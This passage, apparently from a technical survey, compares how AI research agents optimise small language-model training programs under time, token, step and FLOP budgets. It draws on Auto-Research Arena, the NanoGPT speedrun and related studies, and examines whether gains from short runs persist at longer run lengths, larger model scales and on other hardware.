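- Beam Search keeps up to four programs and tries two changes to each before choosing the next four.
- AutoScientists coordinates a decentralised team of agents.
- Arbor, the system from *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, organises its hypotheses in a tree.
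- GEAR evolves a population of research states.
- Heuresis keeps an archive of varied solutions.
- TPE is a conventional tuning method that chooses values for a preset list of settings and cannot rewrite code.

They ran the first six with two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the best result on each of the four tracks that best match the budgets discussed so far, which came from Opus 5 every time, and TPE's result for comparison.

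| Track | Reference program | Best result | Harness | TPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 600 s | 210 s (−65%) | Sequential Search | 510 s (−15%) |
| Tokens | 398.98 million | 152.46 million (−62%) | Sequential Search | 387.71 million (−3%) |
| Steps | 761 | 267 (−65%) | AutoScientists | 753 (−1%) |
| FLOPs per token | 239.08 million | 52.15 million (−78%) | AutoScientists | 100.27 million (−58%) |

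With GPT-6 Astra, GEAR had the best result on all four of these tracks. On the other five tracks, the best results reduced:

- parameters from 50.33 million to 13.20 million
- training memory from 43.96 to 0.37 GiB
- memory per user request from 33,790 to 1 KiB
- the time to generate 512 tokens from 465 to 50 milliseconds
- the time to process a long prompt and then generate 512 tokens from 642 to 29 milliseconds.

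TPE's results show that how much ordinary tuning can save depends on the target. By changing settings alone, TPE cut FLOPs per token by more than half, probably because a smaller model needs less arithmetic, but it saved almost no steps or tokens. The large savings in steps and tokens came from agents that could rewrite the program.

The best harness also varied by track. With Opus 5, AutoScientists ranked first on the step track and fifth on the token track. Heuresis ranked last among the language-model harnesses on steps but second on tokens. The comparison has one result per harness, model and track, so luck may explain some of these differences.

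### What each track produced

A single program could have roughly matched the best results for time, tokens and steps. The step track's winner took 267 steps. At the default batch size, that many steps use 140 million tokens, fewer than the token track's winner used, and at the reference program's speed they take about 210 seconds, the same as the time track's winner. The step winner may have used a larger batch, in which case it needed more tokens and probably more time. But the scores alone do not show that these three targets led to different kinds of program.

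The ideas behind the results are more informative. Chen and colleagues catalogued 32 distinct findings, and the searches accepted 20 of them as improvements. The table gives examples.

| Track | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Time | A square-root curve for the final fall in the learning rate; a learned gate on the output of each attention head; value embeddings in different layers |
| Tokens | Less weight decay; two half-width feed-forward layers in place of one |
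| Steps | A shorter attention window |
| FLOPs per token | Feed-forward layers that look up part of their input in a table |
| Parameters | One stored layer used eight times; one table shared by all the value embeddings |
| Training memory | An Adam optimizer that stores one average of squared gradients per token in the embedding tables, instead of one per weight |
| Memory per request | Attention layers that share stored keys and values |

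The examples for time, tokens and steps come only from the ideas that Chen and colleagues later reused in a one-hour run.

The lookup layers show the target's influence most clearly. A feed-forward layer normally multiplies its input by one large matrix, applies a simple function and multiplies the result by another. The agent divided these matrices into groups so that each output depended on only some of the inputs, which takes fewer multiplications. To make up for the lost capacity, it added a vector from a table with one entry per vocabulary token. A gate that depends on the context controls how much of that vector the layer uses. Reading from a table takes almost no arithmetic, so the track's FLOP count barely rises. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula would have made the idea much less attractive.

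The ideas from the time, token and step tracks are less specific to their targets. Lower weight decay or a better learning-rate curve could help on any of the three. The shorter attention window is surprising for the step track, since using less compute per step has no direct benefit there. It may have helped the model learn in a short run, and it may also have freed some of the track's FLOP allowance for use elsewhere in the model.

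The quality threshold also affected what the searches found. In shorter searches of 30 experiments, Sequential Search reduced the model to 26.5 million parameters with a BPB threshold of 1.02, 18.9 million with a threshold of 1.05 and 0.69 million with a threshold of 2.0. The reused layer comes from a search with the loosest threshold and the lookup layer from one with the tightest, so their differences do not come from the targets alone.

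### One program measured in two ways

Chen and colleagues also took three programs from one track and continued the search on another. They measured each program on the new target before continuing, which shows how much a gain on one measure carries over to another.

| Minimised first | Minimised second | Second measure in the reference program | After the first search | After the second search |
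|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (−72%) | FLOPs per token | 239.08 million | 113.80 million (−52%) | 75.46 million |
| Parameters (−72%) | Training time | 600 s | 570 s (−5%) | 450 s |
| FLOPs per token (−72%) | Generation time without stored keys and values | 552 ms | 520 ms (−6%) | 65 ms |

A program with 72% fewer FLOPs per token generated text only 6% faster. When agents then minimised generation time directly, they cut it by a further 87% without changing the FLOP count. Most of the speedup therefore came from changes that do not affect the FLOP count. These results are for generation, where the program produces one token at a time. The gap between FLOP savings and time savings may be smaller in training.

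The search on training time shortened training by 21% but made the model 25% larger, which went against the earlier gain. There was only one search per sequence, and no matching search started from the reference program, so the results do not show whether starting from an earlier discovery helps. The figures for the reference program and the program after the first search are still comparable, because neither depends on the second search.

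### Limits of the comparison

The FLOP track minimises FLOPs per token and lets training last up to 600 seconds, with no budget for total FLOPs. At the reference program's FLOP/s, the winner could train on 4.6 times as many tokens in that time with the same total arithmetic. The track therefore favours programs that process a lot of text with few FLOPs per token, even if they learn little from each token. Under a total FLOP budget, the extra tokens would count towards the limit.

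The limits on other resources also make the tracks more alike. On the time, token and step tracks, a candidate may not exceed the reference program's parameter count, training memory or FLOPs per token. The 600-second limit applies even where time is not the target. If the reference program needs all 761 steps, the invented optimizer with r = 0.85 and k = 1.25 needs 647, but its slower steps leave time for only about 610. On the step track, it would miss the BPB threshold and fail to qualify, even though it needs 15% fewer steps.

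An agent could keep such an optimizer later in the search, once other changes had left some time unused. Still, a step budget without a time limit, as in the NanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track, could lead to slower and more elaborate methods than this one.

### Agents that minimised steps

In May 2026, Prime Intellect published the results of two weeks of work on that track by two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Together they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950. The human record was 2,990 steps.

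Both final programs combine modified versions of Muon with SOAP, another of the matrix methods that Wen and colleagues compared. Contra-Muon, a variant by a speedrun contributor, changes the update after Muon's matrix calculation. Claude Code used it for the first 2,500 steps and applied SOAP to the feed-forward matrices and the value matrices in attention. Both programs also control the size of the weights and updates. Their learning-rate schedules are longer than the runs. Claude Code's covers 3,050 steps, so the learning rate is still falling when the model reaches the target.

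None of these changes is meant to make a step faster, and the matrix calculations in SOAP take extra time. The new record would save time over the tuned Muon baseline of 3,250 steps only if its steps took less than 1.11 times as long as the baseline's, which the track does not test.

A step budget also makes it easy to accumulate unnecessary components. Prime Intellect observed that the agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When it had them remove components one at a time and retune some settings, Claude Code's record improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been harmful. A component that neither helps nor harms learning doesn't change the step count, so only a separate check would remove it. Under a time budget, removing that component would count as an improvement if it had been slowing the program measurably.

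The agents' ideas came mostly from people. In one round, Prime Intellect required every proposal to pass a novelty check meant to rule out recombined ideas from the public leaderboard, papers and earlier runs, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the other rounds, the agents could read the speedrun's public code submissions. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only after a restart, when it fetched the latest submissions again.

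The agents also sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, then dropped it when the result was poor. Prime Intellect gives the example of SOAP, which the agents dropped in the first round but which later became part of both final programs. Poor tuning can therefore make a search miss a method that suits its budget.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a follow-up by Prime Intellect, reports 153 autonomous runs with 18 models. The agents had no internet access, and each run started from the baseline of 3,290 steps. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days. The latest human claim was 2,600 steps.

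The successful changes were again improvements to the optimizer and its schedule:

- better preconditioning, which rescales the gradient using information about its past values
- upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates
- a learning rate that stays high for longer
- averaging the weights near the end of training.

Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. So agents without access to the human records still arrived at the same families of changes, partly because the track's rules allow little else.

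### What searches against the clock found

The wall-clock track of the NanoGPT speedrun has produced a much wider range of changes. Contributors made steps cheaper in several ways:

- They moved the output layer to 8-bit arithmetic.
- They had the CPU fetch and index the next part of the dataset while the GPUs trained on the current one.
- They gave most layers a short attention window and widened the windows as training progressed.
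- They updated the embedding and output weights only every second step, which halved the communication between GPUs for those weights.

Contributors have also accepted more steps in return for faster ones. One contributor removed the model's first feed-forward layer and added some steps to make up part of the loss in quality. In terms of the earlier formula, r × k fell below 1 but r rose above 1, so the change would have failed under a step budget.

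METR classified the 77 records up to March 2026 and found that architecture dominated the early records, attention and parallel processing became more important in the middle period, and work on optimizers and kernels increased later. One record cut the time by 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for running different attention patterns efficiently.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent improved distributed training and the gates on skip connections, another combined the loss calculation's operations into one kernel, and a third improved how a kernel reads memory. The fourth raised the minimum learning rate, trained on shorter sequences first, and discovered that an attention window setting had had no effect in the compiled code for months. At least three of the four records included work on the program's efficiency, which would not help on the step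 track.

In July, METR (2026) reported its own agent runs on this track. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds and had up to 32 H100s, with spending of up to $10,000 per run. After repeated tests, METR put the total improvement at about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The table shows the five largest of the seven changes that the speedrun's maintainer considered worth merging.

| Change | Model | Estimated saving in time | Source of the saving |
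|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter schedule with a larger share for the final stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Fewer steps |
| A narrower short attention window in the final stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Cheaper steps |
| An average of recent output-layer weights for the final loss check | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Lower loss at the same step |
| Faster preparation of data on the CPU | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Cheaper steps |
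| No updates to some small parameters in the last 40 steps | GPT-5.5 | 0.1–0.2% | Cheaper steps |

These estimates are rough. The five savings METR lists for GPT-5.5, including one the maintainer rejected, add up to more than the 1% METR measured for the final program.

The shorter schedule would have looked like a much larger improvement if measured in steps instead of time. It cut the number of steps from 1,450 to 1,390, about 4%, but saved less than 1% of the time. The remaining steps must therefore have been about 3% slower on average, probably because more of them fell in the final stage, which uses longer contexts.

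GPT-5.5 found the data-loading change by examining step times in its training logs, and the maintainer called it the "coolest one" of the batch. But most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants were combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Prime Intellect's step-counting agents also spent much of their time on settings. The budget determined which trials counted as progress, but both groups of agents searched in similar ways.

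### When more arithmetic takes less time

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* tested agents on two further tasks with wall-clock limits or targets. In the first, agents had a fixed time to train a 12-layer nanochat model and tried to raise its average score on standard tests.

The original model used short attention windows in three of every four layers. This reduces arithmetic, but on the GPUs in the experiment, those layers ran through a slow general-purpose routine. An agent responsible for system performance gave every layer a full window so that all 12 could use a faster routine, which saved time despite the added arithmetic. Under a FLOP budget, the change would have been a disadvantage unless the wider windows improved learning enough to offset the extra arithmetic.

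Later agents used the recovered time to train on more text. They raised the target ratio of training tokens to parameters from 12 to 100 and then 130, and the test score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244. The extra tokens account for much of this gain. A faster attention routine alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in the ratio, so the starting program had probably left much of its time limit unused. A token budget would have prevented all of this extra training.

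In the second task, agents tried to minimise the time it took to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Over 97 trials, they cut it by 4.6%, from 26.356 to 25.146 seconds. The first gain came from skipping most of the validation checks, which the program used only for its logs. The agents then shortened training and raised the learning rate. One version finished in 25.165 seconds but narrowly missed the accuracy requirement, and a later agent restored the accuracy with a faster warm-up.

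Skipping the checks was an improvement because the timer covered the whole process. Karpathy's timer excludes evaluation, so the same edit would have gained little or nothing under it. The shorter schedule would also have been an improvement when measured in steps or tokens, if the batch size stayed the same.

### Time budgets also reward better learning

Searches with a time budget can find improvements other than faster code. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists some of the changes behind the 11% saving that Karpathy's agent achieved on nanochat. The agent added a scale factor whose absence had left attention spread over too many tokens, and regularised the value embeddings. It also widened the attention windows and adjusted AdamW's settings, the weight-decay schedule and the initial weights.

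Most of these changes hardly affect the time or compute a step takes, so they would probably have been improvements under all four budgets. The wider windows make each step slower, but they helped enough to make up for the extra time. Nanochat was already well tuned, but it evidently still had ordinary learning problems to fix. The choice of budget matters more once a program has few such problems left and the remaining ideas involve a trade-off.

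Batch size is the most common trade-off. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent minimising BPB settled on a batch of 131,072 tokens, a quarter of autoresearch's default, which gave it about 2,720 steps per run. It concluded that more steps were better than a larger model "for this compute budget". It also used attention windows of 128 tokens in four of every five layers. A step budget would have discouraged the smaller batch and would not have rewarded the compute saved by the short attention windows.

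### The effect of the editing rules

The NanoGPT tracks make the budget appear more influential than it is. On the step track, agents may not change the model, the data or the batch size, so they could not have kept a new attention window or a smaller batch even if the contest had measured time. On the wall-clock track, they may change almost everything, including the GPU code and how the program loads data. The difference in rules, as well as the difference in budget, therefore explains why agents found new optimizers on the step track and faster kernels on the wall-clock track.

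The starting programs differ as well. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* starts its step-track task from a well-tuned Muon so that simple changes to settings are unlikely to bring large gains. The specialist agents' nanochat program had a much more obvious weakness in its slow attention layers. Whatever the budget, an agent tends to find the improvements that its starting program is missing.

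Auto-Research Arena avoids both problems because all its tracks share one starting program and the same permitted edits. Its evidence that the target affects what a search finds is strongest when the measure omits a resource that agents can use instead, as with table lookups on the FLOP track. The evidence is weaker for time, tokens and steps, because the winners' scores are similar and the time limit applies to all three. A more decisive test would repeat each search several times and measure every winner in all four units.

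## Whether gains from short runs last in longer runs and larger models

Researchers run short experiments because these use little compute. Few people need a model trained for only five minutes, so researchers hope that the winning changes will also help in longer runs or larger models. Karpathy, whom Kahn quotes, expects AI laboratories to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This saves compute only if the ideas keep enough of their advantage at each stage.

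The experiments so far suggest that short runs are useful for ruling out bad settings but much less useful for choosing among the better ones. Short runs favour small models, small batches and lowering the learning rate early, but these choices can do worse than the alternatives in longer runs.

### Five settings at 2, 5 and 10 minutes

An autoresearch log shows which edits the agent kept, but because each edit builds on the last, it does not show how much any one setting matters or whether it would matter as much in a longer run. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) measured both on an adapted autoresearch loop.

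The study gave each of five settings a low and a high value, which makes 32 possible combinations. It tested 16 of them, chosen so that each setting is high in eight and low in eight. A setting's effect is the average BPB of the eight combinations where it is high minus the average of the eight where it is low. Because the study tested only half the combinations, it cannot separate the effect of one setting from the joint effect of the other four. Joint effects of four settings are usually negligible.

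Each combination had one run at 2 minutes and five runs with different random seeds at each of 5 and 10 minutes. Including the follow-up experiments, the study covers 613 runs, all but 44 of them on one A100. In the table, a positive number means the high value made BPB worse.

| Setting | Low and high value | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 262,144 and 524,288 tokens | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
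| Depth | 6 and 8 layers | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| Width divided by depth | 48 and 72 | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Learning rate for the weight matrices | 0.03 and 0.05 | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Share of the run spent lowering the learning rate | 0.25 and 0.50 | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

The last setting had no detectable effect at 5 or 10 minutes. The other four had detectable effects, even after a correction for testing several effects at once.

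Larger batches and larger models are both penalized because they allow fewer updates within a fixed time. In a two-minute run, losing those updates hurts results badly. In a longer run, even the slower program makes enough updates to learn the easy patterns, and the less noisy gradients of a large batch help more.

nanochat's *Scaling Laws* gives a rule for this: the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.383. The rule comes from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues in *Power Lines* (2025). By this rule, the best batch size doubles each time the amount of training text grows about sixfold. An agent that halves the batch in a five-minute run may therefore need to undo the change in a 30-minute run.

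A penalty can shrink without a reversal coming, because the differences between all the programs shrink as they train. The gap between the best and worst of the 16 combinations fell from 0.212 BPB at 5 minutes to 0.075 at 10 minutes. As a share of that gap, the batch penalty rose slightly, from 39% to 46%, and the depth penalty hardly changed. Only the width penalty clearly fell, from 21% to 8%.

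Depth and width also interact, which the averages don't show. The program multiplies depth by the width ratio and rounds up to a multiple of 128, so the eight-layer models were either 384 or 640 wide, and the widest ones were very slow. At an intermediate ratio of 64, eight layers of width 512 trailed six layers of width 384 by 0.117 at 2 minutes and 0.019 at 5 minutes, but the two were level at 10 minutes.

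### The reversal at 60 minutes

Chavarro Polania then trained four programs for an hour, with four seeds each. The first was the best of the 16 combinations at 10 minutes. The second came from a 20-run search that kept each improvement and built on it, as autoresearch does. The third had eight layers and the intermediate width ratio, and the fourth was a control from outside the region of good settings.

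| Program | Layers | Parameters (millions) | BPB at 10 minutes | BPB at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate width ratio | 8 | 50.3 | 1.0963 | 0.9745 |
| Winner of the step-by-step search | 6 | 39.8 | 1.0903 | 0.9818 |
| Best of the 16 combinations | 6 | 39.8 | 1.0889 | 0.9843 |
| Control | – | – | 1.1403 | 1.0016 |

The three good programs finished in the reverse of their 10-minute order, while the control stayed last. The deeper model beat the search winner by 0.0073, about seven standard errors, and each of its four runs beat all four of the winner's. The lead grew to about 0.015 after 12 hours and stayed there at 24 hours, although these longer tests had only two runs per program. The deeper model also led on a second machine.

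A better search method would probably not have avoided the problem. Chavarro Polania also tried random search with a 10-minute limit, in five sets of 16 runs, and all five winners had six layers and the smaller batch size. The time limit favoured those settings, so every method that searched effectively ended up with them.

The winner at 60 minutes has 26% more parameters than its two closest rivals, and the programs may differ in other settings too. As Chavarro Polania points out, the test therefore cannot show whether the intermediate width was a clever refinement or a larger model simply does better with an hour of training. In either case, the 10-minute ranking predicted the 60-minute ranking poorly. The winner also has the same depth, width and parameter count as autoresearch's default model, so an agent that started from the default and judged edits at 10 minutes could have moved away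 from the better size.

When such a reversal happens depends on training speed as well as elapsed time. The study ran without compilation, on a slower GPU than Karpathy's, and needed about an hour to reach scores near the 0.9979 that Karpathy's reference program reached in five minutes. If the scores are comparable, which the shared code and data suggest, an hour in this study corresponds roughly to five minutes on Karpathy's H100. That would explain why Karpathy's agent could gain from a ninth layer in five minutes when extra depth still hurt in this study. An experiment's length is easier to interpret if its report gives the number of tokens as well as the time.

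### Ten-minute programs trained for an hour

Chen and colleagues tested complete programs instead of single settings. They took two programs from each of Auto-Research Arena's time, token and step tracks and trained them unchanged, from scratch, for 60 minutes. Agents had developed these programs in runs of up to 10 minutes.

The savings at 30 minutes compare each program with the point at which the reference program reached the same BPB. GEAR's token-track program, for example, reached 0.9593 after 30 minutes and 1.004 billion tokens. The reference program needed about 47.6 minutes and 1.771 billion tokens, so the saving is 43.3% of the tokens.

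| Track | Harness | Saving at 30 minutes | BPB at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Steps | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Steps | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |
| – | Reference program | – | 0.9295 |

All six programs were ahead of the reference program at 30 minutes and behind it at 60. GEAR's program stayed ahead until about 51 minutes, while the other token-track program and the two time-track programs fell behind between about 42 and 46 minutes.

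The learning-rate schedule explains much of this pattern. Lowering the learning rate usually produces a quick drop in loss because the optimizer settles, but it also ends most of the learning. In the AutoScientists program from the time track, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, and BPB was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes. GEAR's program kept a learning rate of 2% from about 27 minutes, and its BPB improved only from 0.9593 to 0.9478.

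The schedules probably ended early because of how the tracks score programs. A program on any of the three tracks gets its result at the first check where its BPB is below 1.05, so an agent gains by finishing the schedule just before that point. With Opus 5, the best AutoScientists program on the time track qualified at 240 seconds, which is 40% of the 600-second limit, and 24 minutes is 40% of an hour. The schedule appears to have stretched with the time limit but still ended 40% of the way through. Counting tokens or steps instead of seconds would not have prevented the early ending.

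The schedules also make both comparisons unfair. At 30 minutes, the agents' programs had finished lowering their learning rates but the reference program had not, so the savings of 28% to 43% are probably too high. Kaddour and colleagues found the same mistake in several papers on efficient training. At 60 minutes, only the reference program had a schedule suited to the length of the run, so the results may understate the value of the agents' other changes. A fairer test would run every program separately for 30 and 60 minutes, each time with a schedule that ends when the run does.

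Chen and colleagues' one-hour search gives some evidence about those other changes. Their agent could select, combine and modify ideas from the short searches in runs of up to an hour. None of the 56 valid candidates beat the reference program in the first round, but 44 of 56 did in the second and all 25 did in the last. The best reached a BPB of 0.9112, against 0.9295 for the reference program at the same model size. According to the records, ten of its ideas came from the short searches, including lower weight decay and a shared table for the value embeddings.

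Ideas from 10-minute runs could contribute to a better one-hour program, but only after more one-hour experiments. Chen and colleagues did not run a matching search without the library, so the library's share of the gain is unknown. An agent with 305 one-hour runs might have found similar improvements without it.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

If longer runs test changes more reliably, a loop could use them, but it would then complete fewer runs. Chen and colleagues divided 20 GPU-hours in four ways, and their results show how severe this trade-off can be. Each time, they used Beam Search to look for the smallest model with a BPB below 2.0.

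| Maximum seconds per run | Completed candidates | Parameters of the best model | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 60 | 123,272 | 1.986 |
| 2,400 | 30 | 3,194,960 | 1.202 |
| 4,800 | 15 | 11,542,672 | 1.061 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 7,864,464 | 1.152 |

The search with 60 short runs cut the model almost as far as the limit allowed. The other searches stopped well short of the limit, probably because they ran out of attempts. Beam Search tries up to eight candidates per round, so with 12 runs it has only two or three rounds in which to build on earlier results.

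This target favours short runs because a tiny model needs little training to get below such a loose limit. A search for the lowest BPB might have favoured a different division. Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found the best division, since the four searches differed in more than run length.

### Larger nanochat models

The most encouraging evidence comes from nanochat. According to Karpathy's *Leaderboard* notes, the agent found its changes on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, which cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%. Five identical runs of the larger model averaged a test score of 0.2690, above GPT-2's 0.2565.

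Most of the saving came from better learning per token, which carried over to a longer run and a model twice as deep. Karpathy cut the number of training tokens per parameter from 9.5 to 8.7, or by 8.4%, and the larger model still reached a slightly better validation BPB than before (0.71808 against 0.71854). Training time fell by 10.9%, so each token also took about 3% less time.

In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy reported a second round that cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The successful changes included new architecture code as well as better settings. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, where contributors had already tested many of them on another model. Their success in nanochat is therefore less surprising than that of the first round's changes.

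The 11% saving is the combined effect of all 20 changes from the first round, so some of them may have done nothing for the larger model, or even harmed it. Nanochat's rules require a change to work across models of different depths, which discourages changes that suit only one size.

The best batch size, for example, did not carry over to a larger model. Karpathy had found that 524,288 tokens worked well for the 12-layer model, but twice as many worked better for a 26-layer model. Doubling the batch and training on 3% fewer tokens reduced the larger model's training time by 5.4%. Karpathy then replaced the fixed batch size with a formula based on the model's depth.

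### Choices that reversed on a harder task

An agent can also carry a choice over to a setting where it hurts performance. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) covers about 100 experiments on a vision transformer and describes three choices whose effect on accuracy changed sign between tasks. The agent first tuned a 5.8-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes, then moved to a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

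| Choice | CIFAR-10, smaller model | CIFAR-100, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Add mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Add label smoothing, which discourages full confidence in one class | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Remove drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the model in training | +0.46 | −0.60 |

Mixup, label smoothing and drop-path are all forms of regularisation. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class, and a larger model can memorise them more easily. Regularisation therefore helped the large model, although it had merely slowed the small one down.

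The dataset, the model size and parts of the evaluation changed together, so the results do not show which change caused the reversals. Safdar and Saadeldin did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs, and the 0.13-point effect of label smoothing could easily be chance. The pattern across all three choices is more convincing than the result for any one choice.

Not every finding reversed. On both datasets, the agent found that a deeper model did better than a wider one with the same number of parameters. But it reused its old training settings on the new task, and retested them only because a person had told it to retune at the new scale.

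### Why AutoML rankings were more stable

One study appears to contradict these results. *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) compared 11 automated machine learning (AutoML) frameworks, which choose and tune models for tables of data, on 104 tasks with time limits of 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The correlation between the rankings at different limits was above 0.96, and a version of AutoGluon came first at every limit.

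The limits in that study are search budgets, so in five minutes a framework may train many small models, most of them to completion. Autoresearch uses five minutes as the run budget for a single language model that would keep improving for hours. Campero Jurado and colleagues suggest that most of the useful search may happen in the first five minutes, and that the datasets may be small enough for short limits to suffice. They also think that each framework's rank may depend largely on its search method and the models it considers. They warn that the result may not hold for other benchmarks or framework versions.

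The rankings also average over 104 tasks, and the 5-minute and 60-minute rankings matched less closely on individual datasets. A high correlation does not guarantee that the shorter run ranks the right candidate first. With 11 candidates, swapping the top two lowers the rank correlation only to 0.99, but an automated loop that keeps only the top-ranked program would keep the wrong one.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible because large differences usually persist, while small ones may not. Chavarro Polania's control was far behind at 10 minutes and still ranked last after 24 hours on the same machine. An agent that has already removed the obvious faults is choosing among changes that make only small differences.

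### Which changes should last

A scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study helps explain why model size is so sensitive to run length:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the lowest loss that any model could reach. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little training.

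Suppose that after 10 minutes a small model has a second term of 0.30 and a third term of 0.40. A larger model has a second term of 0.20, but it processes less text in the same time, so its third term is 0.55. The two terms add up to 0.70 for the small model and 0.75 for the larger one, so the small model is ahead. If the third term halves whenever the amount of text quadruples, then after 40 minutes the totals are 0.50 and 0.475, and the larger model is ahead. These figures are invented, but in any pair of models with the same trade-off, the larger one will eventually overtake the smaller.

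This reversal affects time and FLOP budgets, under which a larger model trains on less text. With equal tokens, or equal steps at a constant batch size, the larger model in the example would lead from the start, by 0.60 to 0.70. Token and step budgets avoid this mistake, but short runs can still mislead under both in other ways.

| Change | Why a short run may favour it | Budgets affected | What to expect in a longer run |
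|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | It processes more text | Time, FLOPs | The lack of capacity starts to matter |
| A smaller batch | It allows more updates | Time, FLOPs, tokens | The best batch size grows |
| An early fall in the learning rate | It lowers the loss quickly | All four | Learning stops too soon |
| Less regularisation | The model has little repeated text to memorise | All four | The model may overfit once text repeats |

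The best weight decay, a form of regularisation, depends on run length even if the text never repeats. Earlier work had suggested keeping B ÷ (ηλD) constant, where B is now the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. A run with 12 times as much text would then need a twelfth of the weight decay, if the batch size and learning rate stayed the same. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best value of B ÷ (ηλD) changes with the number of tokens per parameter, so the correction is more complicated. Either way, a weight decay chosen in a five-minute run is unlikely to be the best one for an hour-long run.

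Some edits in Karpathy's own sessions depend on run length. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reports that in one session of 83 experiments the agent kept changes that halved the batch size, lengthened the learning rate decay and made the attention window much shorter. A shorter window reduces the compute per step, which helps most when time is scarce, but it also limits how much context the model can learn to use. All three changes need retesting before use in a long run.

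Gains from fixing bugs should last longest. Nanochat's attention lacked a scale factor, for example, which would hold back a model at any run length and under any budget. This may partly explain why the first round of changes carried over so well.

Faster code that produces the same output keeps its advantage in longer runs, because it saves the same share of every step. That advantage may not carry over to a larger model. For example, an edit that reduces the time a GPU spends waiting for the CPU helps less once larger matrices keep the GPU busy. Better optimizers can also lose part of their advantage as models grow, as Muon did between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters.

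A loop can guard against these problems by adding a second stage of longer runs. One hundred five-minute runs take 8.3 hours, and retraining the best five programs and the reference program for an hour each would take another six hours. Chavarro Polania similarly recommends using short runs to rule out bad settings, repeating the promising ones, and then searching again near the best. Each program in the longer stage needs a learning-rate schedule that fits the new length, or the comparison will repeat the problem in Chen and colleagues' test.

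Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that the agent also record the model size, dataset and run length at which it accepted each change, and retest the most important changes when any of these differ. A formula like nanochat's can reduce this retesting for settings that change predictably, such as batch size.

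## Whether gains carry over to other hardware

A five-minute limit allows less training on a slow GPU than on a fast one. Moving a loop to a slower chip is therefore much like shortening its runs, and a change whose benefit depends on run length may help more or less after the move. Chips also differ in which operations they run fastest, so a change can speed up training on one GPU and slow it down on another.

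### A slower chip as a shorter run

The reference program of Auto-Research Arena takes about 0.8 seconds per step on an A100. In 300 seconds it completes about 375 steps and processes 197 million tokens. On a GPU that is 2.5 times slower at every operation, a step takes 2 seconds, so the run ends after 150 steps and 79 million tokens, which the A100 would reach in two minutes.

Chavarro Polania's screening study gives a rough idea of how far the best settings might shift. The larger batch raised BPB by 0.185 in two-minute runs and by 0.082 in five-minute runs, so an agent on the slower GPU would gain more than twice as much by halving the batch. The penalty for extra depth was also about twice as large in the two-minute runs.

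A change of GPU could also alter which model size performs best. At the intermediate width ratio, eight layers took ten minutes to match six. With a five-minute limit, an agent on a GPU twice as fast as that A100 would have no reason to prefer six layers, while an agent on one 2.5 times slower would find eight layers far behind and reject them immediately.

If every operation slowed down equally, extending runs on the slower GPU to 12.5 minutes would give the same training as five minutes on the faster one, and the same changes would win. However, only about 48 experiments would fit in ten hours, instead of 120.

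### Chips that are fast at different things

The speed ratio between two chips varies by operation, because a GPU's speed depends on its arithmetic rate for some operations and on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, for others. *InfraRSI* (2026), which describes an agent system for speeding up the training of large models, lists the arithmetic rate and bandwidth of three related Nvidia GPUs. The H100 can do 989 TFLOP/s and move 3.35 terabytes per second. The H20 can do only 148 TFLOP/s but moves 4.0 terabytes per second. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second.

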